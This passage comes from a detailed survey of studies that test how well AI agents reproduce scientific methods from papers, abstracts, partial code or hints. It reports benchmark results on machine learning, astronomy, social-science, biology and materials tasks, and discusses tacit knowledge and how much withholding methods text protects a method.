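The agent also had a good deal of help from a workflow built by Hans and Bilionis, which kept a record of every target and would not mark the work complete until each one had evidence from an actual run. An output counted as evidence only if it was linked to the passages or equations in the paper that justified the program. This requirement was meant to stop the agent from substituting another method. If the agent stopped too soon, it received up to ten prepared messages with instructions to continue. The workflow directly counters early stopping and unchecked work, which are both common failures in *RECLAIM*.

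Hans and Bilionis ran no comparison without the workflow and used a different model, so their results don't show that the workflow caused most of the difference. The two studies are compatible. An agent can rebuild a method from its paper quite reliably when the model is strong, the method is compact, the target is broad and a system keeps the agent working. Weaker models working alone to reproduce an exact number usually fail.

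### Hiding only part of the code

Removing pieces of code from the same papers tests the effect of missing code more directly. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed one to five functions at a time from the code of four machine-learning papers. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, and these averaged 26 lines. The agent could read the paper, with its numerical results removed, and the rest of the code. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passed if every result was within 5% of the original code's result.

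The pass rate fell steeply when a second function went missing. The last column below shows what it would have been if an agent's success on each function were independent of its success on the other:

| Model | One function hidden | Two hidden | Two hidden, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
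| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Most of the fall therefore comes from multiplying the chances of getting each function right. An agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time (0.365²) and five right 0.6% of the time. Most models were close to zero with five functions hidden. The observed rates for two functions are lower than the last column, but there were only 94 such tasks, so the difference for GPT-4o is about four tasks. Hiding more functions also meant that the results of more experiments had to agree.

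A modest gain in reliability on each part of a method could turn a model that usually fails at whole methods into one that usually succeeds. If a method needs 20 functions and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, an agent that writes each function correctly 95% of the time would get the whole method right about 36% of the time. At 99%, it would succeed about 82% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are not independent and an agent can find some by running the program.

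Running the program helped Kim and colleagues' agents a lot. Their first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, but 18.6% of runs recovered from a crash and ended with correct code. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks when it could choose its own next step, but only 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence without debugging. Errors that don't cause a crash, such as a function computing the wrong quantity, are harder to notice, and the agent had little to check its results against because the paper's numbers had been removed.

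Repeated attempts also helped. GPT-4o's rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when the best of five attempts counted. The gain was smaller when models had to pick their own best attempt.

Kim and colleagues also tested the agents without the paper. With one function hidden, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the 85 tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The agents could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. The paper helped more when more functions were hidden, and with four hidden, agents without it failed every time.

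Publishing a method's code with one important piece removed may not protect the method. The rest of the program shows the missing function's inputs and required outputs, and often how the authors tend to write similar code. In this test, that context helped GPT-4o about as much as the paper itself did.

*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language processing. Besides the paper and the surrounding code, agents received a written description of the missing function's purpose, inputs and outputs, along with any extra steps it required. Success on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence that the published text was enough.

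The grading is useful because it separates the idea from its execution. Tests with known answers check whether the function works. A model judge also compares it with the original and sorts it into one of three groups: wrong logic, right logic with a faulty implementation, or fully correct. An attempt in the second group is a method match but not a functional match. The tests and the judge can also disagree. In an example Yan and colleagues use to explain their procedure, the judge approves a function that fails its test.

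In tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini sometimes failed to extract what they needed from the paper or to follow the logic across several files. Hans and Bilionis note that a related test, ResearchCodeBench, also turns recent machine-learning papers into coding tasks that a computer can check.

The scores in these 2025 tests are out of date. Yan and colleagues thought that rebuilding a whole paper from scratch was "far beyond existing agents' ability", but little more than a year later models scored about 60% on three *PaperBench* papers. The compounding of many small chances of error is likely to last longer than these scores, since it doesn't depend on the model.

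### Running code that the authors released

If a paper comes with working code, the agent has no method to reconstruct, and its task is mostly installation. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests this case. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, has to install everything the code depends on and run it, and then answers questions about the output. In 2024, the testers' own agent scored 60% on the easiest version. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% on the hardest version, across 45 papers. The same model scored 35.6% with more general instructions and tools, so its score depended a lot on the software around it.

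Current models have largely mastered *CORE-Bench*, and *RECLAIM* describes it as effectively saturated. *RECLAIM*'s own best rate on papers with code, data and weights is only 41%, partly because its models were weaker and partly because its papers were different. *CORE-Bench* includes only papers whose released code is known to reproduce their results. *RECLAIM* used whatever the authors had put online, and its agents had to find the right experiment and get old software working on unfamiliar machines. In 38 of the 400 runs, the agent measured the wrong thing, such as a released model other than the one that produced the target number. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text.

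People also struggle to reproduce papers from released code. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, and succeeded 25% of the time. An agent's high score on a test that excludes papers with broken releases is a poor guide to how it will do on a randomly chosen paper.

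In a much larger exercise in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers of their choice from that year's ICML. The papers were not selected for having working code. Abid (2026) reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Missing materials limited some attempts, and others tested the claims only at a small scale. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper can't be reproduced.

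## What do papers leave out, and can agents supply it?

Even a full paper is a partial description of its method. Authors write for colleagues who already know how such work is usually done, so they leave out whatever seems obvious or tedious. They may not mention how they cleaned the data or why they stopped training when they did. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (2026) lists less obvious omissions, such as approaches the authors tried and abandoned. It also cites a check on papers in the journal *Science*. The checkers could get the underlying materials for only 44% of the papers and reproduced the main findings of only 26%.

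An agent can often fill a gap with the field's usual choice. When a paper omits the size of the training step, for example, an agent that knows the field will probably guess it correctly if the method uses the standard value. If the method works only with a step a hundred times smaller, the same guess will fail, and the agent will have no way to tell from the text. Unusual choices matter more to someone copying a withheld method because they are more likely to be what gives the method its advantage.

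### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to recover omitted details systematically. They started from the sociologist Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and matched each to a resource that might reveal it:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what authors omit because they assume that readers know the earlier work. An agent can look for it in the code of the papers they cite.
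- Somatic tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Collins applies the term to bodily skills such as riding a bicycle. For an agent, Li and colleagues take it to mean whatever the agent can learn only by running the program and watching what happens.
- Collective tacit knowledge is the shared habits of a research community, such as the standard way to prepare a certain type of data. An agent can look for it by comparing many programs from the same field.

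In their formal definition, a detail is tacit if an agent can't determine it from the paper alone but can with all three resources. Whether a detail is tacit therefore depends on the agent. A setting that a weak model has to look up may be obvious to a stronger one. The definition also leaves out any detail that none of the three resources would reveal, such as a well-kept secret.

Li and colleagues built a system called PaperRepro that first ranks the cited papers that have public code and keeps the few most relevant ones. It then divides the target method into parts and decides whether to copy each part from a cited paper, adapt it or write it from scratch. In one example, a recommendation system called PGL needed a graph linking similar items, and two earlier systems, FREEDOM and LATTICE, had code for one. FREEDOM's graph stays fixed during training, while LATTICE's changes. PaperRepro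 rated FREEDOM as more relevant, added a small bonus because it could copy the code unchanged, and chose the fixed graph, which PGL also uses.

Next, PaperRepro runs the program, compares the results with those in the paper, and edits the code until the two are close or the budget runs out. Finally, it applies practices learned from 191 other papers, which it had already reproduced in groups with similar methods. It kept only practices that recurred in roughly half or more of a group's papers and improved results on a separate set of papers. The first practices were mundane, such as keeping all the data on the same processor, and later ones included training tricks and simpler designs.

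The test covered 40 recent papers on recommendation, time series and graph learning. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the rebuilt program's score and the official program's, as a percentage of the larger score. If the official program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04% with Claude Opus 4.5. AutoReproduce, the best of five other systems, also draws on cited code and had a gap of 34.72% with the same model. PaperRepro's gap was below 10% on seven of the ten types of task. It was largest for detecting anomalies in time series (25%) and for recommendations that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images (20%).

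The 10% figure describes a functional match, which PaperRepro aimed for directly by adjusting each program to bring its results closer to the published scores. The evidence for a method match is that experts rated the fidelity of PaperRepro's methods at 8.45 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce.

### Which resource helped most?

Li and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time and measured the gap again on two of the three fields:

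| Part removed | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Analysis of cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Practices from across the field | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of relevant citations | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Feedback helped most, but perhaps mainly by fixing ordinary bugs. If 45% of the programs had crashed without feedback and the rest had done as well as they did with it, the average gap would have been about 50%, close to what Li and colleagues found. A crash caused by a typing error has little to do with tacit knowledge, even if the formal definition implies otherwise.

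Without the field-wide practices, PaperRepro did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, even though it still had the cited code and the feedback. AutoReproduce's gaps averaged 33.2% on recommendation and 36.5% on time series. PaperRepro's lead therefore seems to depend on what it learned from the 191 papers, preparation the other systems didn't get. Someone who wants to copy a method can prepare in the same way if the field has published enough code.

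Removing the selection step reduced performance more than removing the analysis of cited code altogether. Irrelevant code may be worse than none, but the selection step also determines how PaperRepro groups papers when it learns field-wide practices, so removing it affects both the code analysis and the learned practices.

### When several methods fit the same paper

A published number is useful as feedback only if wrong methods fail to reproduce it. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from astronomy. In "The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way" (2022), Rix and colleagues estimated the spread of a population of old stars around the centre of our galaxy at about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or nearly 9,000 light years.

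Wang and colleagues' agents found the concentration of stars in every run but couldn't reproduce the number. The stated selection criteria gave them nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis had used 18,000 to 20,000. The text also left three choices open:

- which stars to include (three options);
- whether to exclude the region near the galaxy's plane (two options);
- whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements (two options).

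Wang and colleagues ran all 12 combinations without using the published number to choose between them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination gave about 2.7.

That combination included the correction for the offset. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the slight shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The correction adds 0.02 milliarcseconds to the parallax. A star near the galaxy's centre, about 8 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of only 0.125 milliarcseconds, so the correction reduces its estimated distance by about 14%.

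Rix and colleagues reported the 0.02 figure in their paper, with a reference, before the calculation that needed it. The agents read it but lacked the judgement to see that it mattered until the 12 runs showed its effect. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection without help.

The matching combination may not be the one that Rix and colleagues used, since one of the 12 results could be close to 2.7 by chance. This risk grows quickly with the number of open choices. Ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 combinations, and an agent that keeps adjusting its program until the number matches could easily stop at a wrong combination.

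Wang and colleagues also audited 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and 11 of them did not specify a unique path from the public material to the reported result. One, on the large-scale structure of the universe, appeared to give three different counts for its simulated samples (330, 1,000 and 200) and omitted the number of angular bins.

It is easy to read too much into the count of 11, because a single open choice was enough to fail a paper, even if every option would have led to nearly the same answer. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the choices only for the Milky Way paper. They warn that some apparent ambiguities may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary files. Their preprint has placeholders instead of the models' names and settings.

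### Details that the paper does state

Agents also get details wrong when the paper states them plainly. Ye and colleagues asked astrophysicists to examine agents' attempts to replicate papers the astrophysicists had written. One paper, on calibrating a radio receiver, gives the equation for deciding how complex a model the data support. OpenAI's o3 used a different equation. Its results rose and fell in roughly the right way, but the peak was in the wrong place.

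Another paper studies the gas that produces the broad component of light from galaxies, so it separates that component from the narrow one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two fairly well in its first task. In the next task, it was explicitly told to reuse that work, but it fitted a single component and recorded the broad one as absent. It later combined numbers from the two analyses, so its final estimates for the gas were wrong.

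Ye and colleagues observed that agents often replaced a stated procedure with a simpler one, and that someone outside the field might not notice. *Beyond Execution* (2026) calls such errors "methodological hallucinations", meaning that the code runs but silently departs from the required method. If an agent ignores an equation it was given, its failure to supply a missing one is weak evidence that leaving the equation out made the method harder to reconstruct.

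The models in these examples date from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still made some in a larger test in the social sciences.

### Social-science papers without their code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 48 papers in economics and political science. Other researchers had already reproduced all 48 with the original code, so faulty originals are unlikely to explain any failures. One model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods that left out the results. The agent got this description, the data and empty tables to fill in, but not the paper or its code.

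The best agent was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model use files and run code. Of the regression coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the original, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. Both figures exclude the 14% of coefficients it left blank.

Agents did worse on whole papers. Kohler and colleagues graded each number from A to F, with an A for numbers within 2% of the original and a B for those within 20%, then averaged the grades for each paper. No agent averaged an A or B on more than about 63% of papers.

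A model judge then compared the agents' code with the original code to find the cause of each discrepancy. It attributed the largest share to papers that omitted or contradicted something in their own code, and the second largest to agents' mistakes. The exact split is uncertain. People confirmed only 33 of the 49 attributions they checked. On a subset of the discrepancies, the original judge, GPT-5.4, attributed 33% to the agents, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45% to them.

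Some of the omissions were tiny. One paper didn't mention that its data used the code 200 for Democrats. Claude assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and got closer to the published numbers. Another paper didn't specify which version of a standard test statistic it reported. Claude used the default from a Python package, and GPT-5.4 reconstructed the version that the authors' software, Stata, would have produced.

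Kohler and colleagues also tested how much a looser description would lower the grades. Their standard description specified every column of every regression, with equations. For ten papers, they replaced it with ordinary prose about as detailed as a well-written methods section. Across two agents, the papers' grades fell by about a third of a grade step, which is within the variation between repeated runs. However, the agents still had the empty tables, whose row and column labels would have supplied some of what the prose left out.

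When the same agent worked on the same paper twice, 25% to 32% of its coefficients differed between the two runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, enough to move an estimate from the centre of the 95% confidence interval to outside it. Part of this variation probably comes from the agent filling gaps in the description differently each time.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents working from a paper's text. They usually understood the claim but often failed to recover the parameters needed to run the calculation. Agents given the original files succeeded 37% to 71% of the time.

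### Laboratory methods

Missing details are a greater obstacle in a laboratory, where feedback is slow. An agent can rerun a faulty program within minutes, but a failed experiment may take weeks and use up materials.

Human replicators have had serious trouble working from published protocols. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team could not design a protocol for any of the 193 without asking the original authors for details missing from the paper. The data needed to calculate the effect size were public for only four experiments.

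The team completed 50 of the experiments, or 26%. That figure doesn't measure how often the protocols were good enough, because *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* lists obstacles besides poor documentation, including authors who didn't share materials and problems that arose during the experiments.

Tests of language models on laboratory methods mostly measure skills related to reconstructing missing details, rather than reconstruction itself. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published biology protocols during real work, and asked models to make the same kind of change. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the rubric marks, and the eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Adapting a protocol requires some of the knowledge that its authors left unstated, such as how an early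 step limits a later one. But the models started from a published protocol and a stated purpose, with no details deleted for them to restore.

*LabCompiler* (2026) comes closer because its system corrects imperfect protocols before turning them into instructions for people and machines. It reports better protocol recovery but leaves validation in a real laboratory to future work.

The most direct test of filling in missing reaction conditions comes from inorganic chemistry. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) asked general-purpose models for the starting materials and furnace temperatures of known reactions. On 1,000 held-out reactions, the best model's first suggestion for the starting materials was right 53.8% of the time, and its first five suggestions included the right answer 66.1% of the time. Temperature predictions were off by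 less than 126 °C on average, about as accurate as those of specialised statistical models. A smaller model trained on both published and model-generated recipes reduced the average error to 73 °C for one type of heating step and 98 °C for another.

The paper describes the general-purpose models as recalling synthesis conditions. The models may have read about these exact reactions or generalised from similar ones. Either way, they can do well on the test by knowing how chemists normally make such materials, and their average error is a poor guide to how they handle the occasional material that needs an abnormal temperature.

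### Usual choices and unusual ones

Nearly all the successes above involve common choices. PaperRepro's library of practices contains only those that many similar papers share, and more than 70% of the code in its first drafts for recommendation and time series came from cited papers. GPT-5.4 found the right test statistic by working out what economists' standard software would do.

The few clear cases where researchers made an unusual choice are less encouraging. Claude guessed the party code wrong, but its guess may well have been the conventional one, since datasets on the US Congress commonly use 100 for Democrats. The models' general knowledge also didn't suggest the calibration step in Lin and Sie's spectral method, and most models left it out.

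PaperRepro may have recovered some unusual settings, since its programs came close to the official scores on recent papers. But Li and colleagues don't report which details it recovered, and a program can come close with the wrong setting if that setting has little effect on the score. None of these studies scored usual and unusual omitted details separately.

By comparing its result with a published score, an agent can learn that a usual choice has failed, but not which one. Suppose a method has 20 settings with five plausible values each, and the agent starts with the usual value for all of them. If one setting is unusual, the agent can find it in at most 80 further runs by changing one setting at a time. If two settings have to change together, it may need about 3,000 runs. If the unusual choice is an extra step that isn't among the 20 settings, changing those settings won't reveal it,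 and the agent has to think of the step on its own.

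## How much is lost when the methods text is withheld?

Publishing only an abstract protects a method if someone trying to copy it does much worse with the abstract than with the full paper. Small comparisons that varied how much information models received gave conflicting results on the size of this gap. Lin and Sie's models produced accurate average spectra only with the methods section, but GPT-4o filled in Kim and colleagues' missing functions about as well without the paper as with it. Larger comparisons from 2026 mostly show a small loss, though some had almost no chance of finding a large one.

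### Abstract or full paper for three biological tools

Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested the kind of tools that a developer might want to protect. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In their October 2026 test, agents received either a paper's abstract or the whole paper with its supplementary material. The agents also had training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. Each of the four models attempted each of the three tools three times in each condition, for a total of 72 attempts, which cost $21 each on average.

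On ProteinMPNN, a tool for designing protein sequences, average fidelity to the original's score rose from 84.5% with the abstract to 92.2% with the full paper. All four models improved on average. With so few attempts, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The share of the gap between random guessing and the original's score that the models recovered rose from about 0.83 to 0.91.

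The choice of model made a bigger difference than how much of the paper the model was given. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% with only the abstract, while the next best model, Kimi K3, averaged 92% with the whole paper.

Twelve hours is a short time to train such a tool, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran ProteinMPNN's own released training code under the same limit. That code reached 89% of the published performance, and Claude Opus 5 scored higher working from the abstract. The researchers don't regard Claude's program as a better tool overall, because the agent was working towards one particular score. They also suggest that agents given the full paper might follow the original design too closely, which could be a mistake when there is so much less time for training.

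The prompts differed in more than the text they included. Only the prompt with the abstract presented the task as replicating a known result. Both prompts allowed any design, and the one with the paper said that the agent need not follow the paper's methods. If that prompt had required a faithful copy, the paper might have helped more, or less if copying closely is a handicap.

For the closed-source molecule tool, agents averaged 100.9% fidelity with the abstract and 99.8% with the paper. This comparison could not have shown much benefit from the paper, because a program whose molecules were all valid would score only 102.6%, and the agents nearly reached that with the abstract. The score covers just one function of a larger product, so an agent that matches that function hasn't copied the whole tool.

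No attempt clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol only looked up known proteins. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% once with the abstract and once with the paper, and scored below 10% in its other four attempts. Even those two successes are doubtful, because at most one of the 100 structures in each batch contained a β-sheet, a common element of natural proteins, compared with 98 of 100 from the original tool.

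Three attempts per condition are too few to show whether the paper helped when one agent's scores range from 0% to 60%. The time limit may also have made success impossible. RFdiffusion3's own training code scored 0% after 12 hours, although Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not try to adapt it to the shorter time.

In a side test with shorter runs, Kimi K3's fidelity on ProteinMPNN fell from 71.9% to zero when the models used their tools through different software. This happened even with the full paper, probably because Kimi K3 struggled to use the new tools. The test had only one attempt in each setting, but it shows that an incidental choice can easily outweigh the effect of the text.

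### Removing the text, then the data

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, withheld more, one step at a time. They mainly asked whether new deep-learning methods in science outperform simple ones. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, and had Claude Opus 5 write one program for each. Each program could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor.

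The starting score came from a trivial prediction, such as always guessing the average. The median share of the gap recovered was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the median program matched or beat the published method.

Ellington and colleagues created eight information conditions for nine tasks, four of them from the same set. With the full paper and all the training data, the median gap recovered was 0.88. It was 0.83 with the abstract and 0.82 with no text from the paper. Neither drop is statistically significant, and on the median task, providing only the abstract reduced the gap recovered by just 0.02.

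Removing data lowered scores more. The median score was 0.80 with the abstract and half of the training examples, 0.62 with a tenth of the examples, and 0.17 with none. In two further conditions, the agent also lost the inputs for the cases it had to predict, and it scored zero with or without the abstract.

The agent was told to build "a reasonable baseline model" and was not asked for the original method. A score of 0.82 without any text therefore means that the agent could do most of the task without the method, not that it worked out 82% of the method. In many of the 36 main tasks, it used decision trees, a standard technique, where the original authors had designed a new neural network.

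Even in the no-text condition, the agent saw the name and type of every column, the measure of success and the required form of the answer. The original researchers had also decided what to measure and collected the right answers for training, which may have been much of the work in some of these studies. They had all released their data. If a company withheld both its data and its methods, someone trying to copy its work would be closer to the 0.17 condition, unless they could get similar data elsewhere.

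A single instruction can make a large difference, as it did when the agent had to predict finger forces from electrical recordings. In the main experiment, the task description asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and the agent scored 1.01. The experiment with eight information conditions left out that description, and the agent scored 0.15 even with the full paper and all the data. On the other three tasks that both experiments shared, the scores matched.

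### Published claims in the social sciences

Withholding the methods also made little difference when an agent had to test a published claim on data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a dataset and a short plain-language claim for each of 180 studies from economics, political science and psychology. A claim might state, for example, that one condition increases an outcome relative to another. Five times per study, the agent had to choose a single analysis, run it and report the result.

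Holtdirk and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. When a study compares two groups, d is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The researchers counted an effect as recovered if the average of the five runs fell within 0.05 of the published value. Eleven studies produced no usable result, which left 169.

The agent recovered 24% of the effects with the full paper, 24% with the methods section removed and 22% with only the abstract. With a looser tolerance of 0.20, the rates were 50%, 52% and 46%. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the sample may be too small to detect a real loss of about five points.

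Changing the model or the prompt made at least as much difference as withholding the methods text. With the full paper, GPT-5.5 recovered 34% of the effects and GLM-5.1 recovered 31%. When Holtdirk and colleagues told Claude to approach the claim as a sceptic, its rate rose from 24% to 28%.

The rates are low partly because the original data for some studies were unavailable, and Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a later replication instead. Even a perfect description of the original analysis would not reliably produce the published effect from new data. Including these studies makes it harder to see any benefit from the methods section.

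The fixed tolerance also favours small effects. The agent recovered about 30% of effects below 0.5 but about 15% of larger ones. If the published effect is close to zero, several different analyses may give an answer within 0.05 of it, so the agent can get credit without finding the right one.

People had already reanalysed 82 of the studies with access to the full papers. On these studies, the agent with the full paper recovered 40% of the effects, compared with 28% for people. With the looser tolerance, the rates were about equal, at 65% for the agent and 66% for people. The agent reached the original study's conclusion in 95% of cases, compared with 83% for people. The agent's rates are higher here than in the full sample because the original data were available for most of these studies.

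This doesn't make the agent a better analyst, because the human analysts were free to choose any analysis they could defend, while the agent was instructed to use the methods section as a guide. The agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. The comparison does suggest that a low recovery rate is normal, even for a skilled person with both the data and the paper.

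Holtdirk and colleagues think the model relies mainly on the claim and the structure of the dataset. Once it has found a plausible way to connect them, further detail changes little. For instance, an experiment with two groups and one outcome leaves few choices. The version without the methods section also kept the results and most of the tables, which often show what variables the authors used.

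Another possibility is that the agent made poor use of the methods when it had them. Given the full paper, it still missed the published effect in 76% of studies. An agent that doesn't follow the methods section will do about as well without it. The abstract-only result would then reflect a weakness in the agent and wouldn't show that the methods were easy to guess.

### Describing the missing idea

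A description helped more in an older test, where neither the data nor the starting program pointed clearly to the answer. In each of 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that Zhao and colleagues used, the agent started from the program that held one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some runs had no hint. Others had one or more of three descriptions of the change:

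- pseudocode, which is an outline of the program's steps;
- a description in ordinary prose;
- a "mini-paper", written like a short research paper.

The test dates from June 2025, and its models are well behind current ones. Without a hint, none recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering 40–43% with the pseudocode, depending on how the surrounding software searched for solutions, 16–26% with the prose, and 12–25% with the mini-paper. Compared with no hint, the mini-paper helped o3-mini only slightly, while the pseudocode roughly doubled its score.

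Adding the prose to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score under every search method. With all three hints, o3-mini reached its best score, 46%, under one search method, but it did better with the pseudocode alone under the other four. Zhao and colleagues suspect that o3-mini was less able to use long prompts.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues think it tried to make the complicated changes the hints described and broke the program, whereas without a hint it often left the program as it was. With all three hints, it did much better and recovered up to 41%.

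Extra background didn't reliably help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the tool with usage examples, both models recovered slightly less of the gap. o3-mini fell from 0.10 to 0.06, and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.09 to 0.07.

In a harder version of the test, o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous attempt. With all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up but only about 20% of the second, compared with about 60% of the second when it started from the real record. It recovered none of the third. A copier whose target combines several withheld improvements has the same problem, since each faulty reconstruction is a worse starting point for the next.

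Most later work on the contest has asked agents to set new records. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records up to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. A few came from AI systems. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that took 1.6% off a record of 96.8 seconds. Two earlier systems, Locus and Hiverge, had made gains of 0.9% and 1.3%.

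In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect had agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on a variant of the contest for two weeks. The agents tried to reach the target in fewer training steps, mainly by changing the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model as it learns. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus got down to 2,930. They needed about 10,000 runs.

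These agents were looking for any improvement, so their results don't show how well they would reconstruct a particular one. The results do suggest that Zhao and colleagues' figure of under 20% without a hint is too low for current models. None of this later work repeats the comparison between hints, so it doesn't show how much a hint would add. Zhao and colleagues stopped at the 21st record, and contributors have since set more than 50 others that a newer version of the test could use.

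Prime Intellect has since tested 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents in its previous experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, and the company thinks they may have focused too much on existing contributions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had a similar worry about following a paper too closely. An agent with more to read may search less widely, which is a disadvantage if any method that scores well counts as a success.

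### Telling an agent the strategy

A withheld method can also be a way of working. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure a material's thermal properties. The agent designed experiments that heated a sample, then fitted a simulator to the temperatures. The sample was itself a more detailed simulation, so the testers knew the true values. In many tasks, the agent's simulator lacked some of the sample's physics, such as a glued joint inside it, so it could fit the readings almost perfectly and still give the wrong properties. For each property, the agent had to report a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

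When the simulator lacked some of the physics, the ranges from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the true value 94% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at their default settings were 62%, 56% and 49%. Weston and colleagues examined Astra's runs and gave the three Claude models a one-paragraph summary of its strategy, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and base the estimates on those data.

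The paragraph improved the estimates but left the models overconfident. Weston and colleagues used a score that rewards narrow ranges and heavily penalises ranges that miss the true value. Opus's score improved 2.5-fold, Haiku's 1.8-fold and Sonnet's 1.6-fold. But the share of ranges that contained the true value rose by only 4 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Haiku, and it did not rise for Sonnet. As the estimates became more accurate, the models also narrowed their ranges. A repeat on fresh tasks gave similar results.

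Simply advising the models to widen their ranges changed nothing. A paragraph of general scientific advice gave a small gain for Opus only.

The hint helped most when the strategy came down to a single action. Some samples conduct heat differently as they get hotter, and gentle heating nearly removes that problem. Opus and Sonnet solved these tasks once they had the hint. It didn't help with a glued joint, which is harder because the agent has to compare temperatures at different depths to distinguish the joint from the material around it. A leaked summary of another method might be useful in the same limited way if it gives the principle but not how to apply it.

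More reasoning helped Opus much more than the hint did. At its maximum reasoning setting and without a hint, Opus improved its score 23-fold, and Weston and colleagues could no longer detect a difference from Astra at its default setting. Opus also wrote about 22 times as much per task.

With more reasoning, Opus came close to a functional match with Astra but used a different method. It ran a low-power heating experiment in only 18% of these tasks, compared with 70% for Astra. Instead, it chose more carefully which of its existing data to rely on and reported ranges that better reflected its uncertainty. With the hint, Opus adopted much of Astra's method but did not become as reliable.

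### Why the text can seem unimportant

Side by side, the main results are:

| Task | Score | Fullest text | Less text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | Average fidelity | 92.2% (paper) | 84.5% (abstract) | Not tested |
| Closed molecule tool | Average fidelity | 99.8% (paper) | 100.9% (abstract) | Not tested |
| RFdiffusion3 | Clear reproductions | 0 of 12 (paper) | 0 of 12 (abstract) | Not tested |
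| Nine prediction tasks | Median gap recovered | 0.88 (paper) | 0.83 (abstract) | 0.82 |
| Social-science claims | Effects recovered | 24% (paper) | 24% (no methods), 22% (abstract) | Not tested |
| Speedrun, o3-mini | Average gap recovered | 0.24–0.46 (all hints) | 0.40–0.43 (pseudocode), 0.12–0.25 (mini-paper) | Under 0.20 |
| Thermal properties, Claude Opus 5.5 | Ranges containing the truth | 66% (strategy) | Not comparable | 62% |

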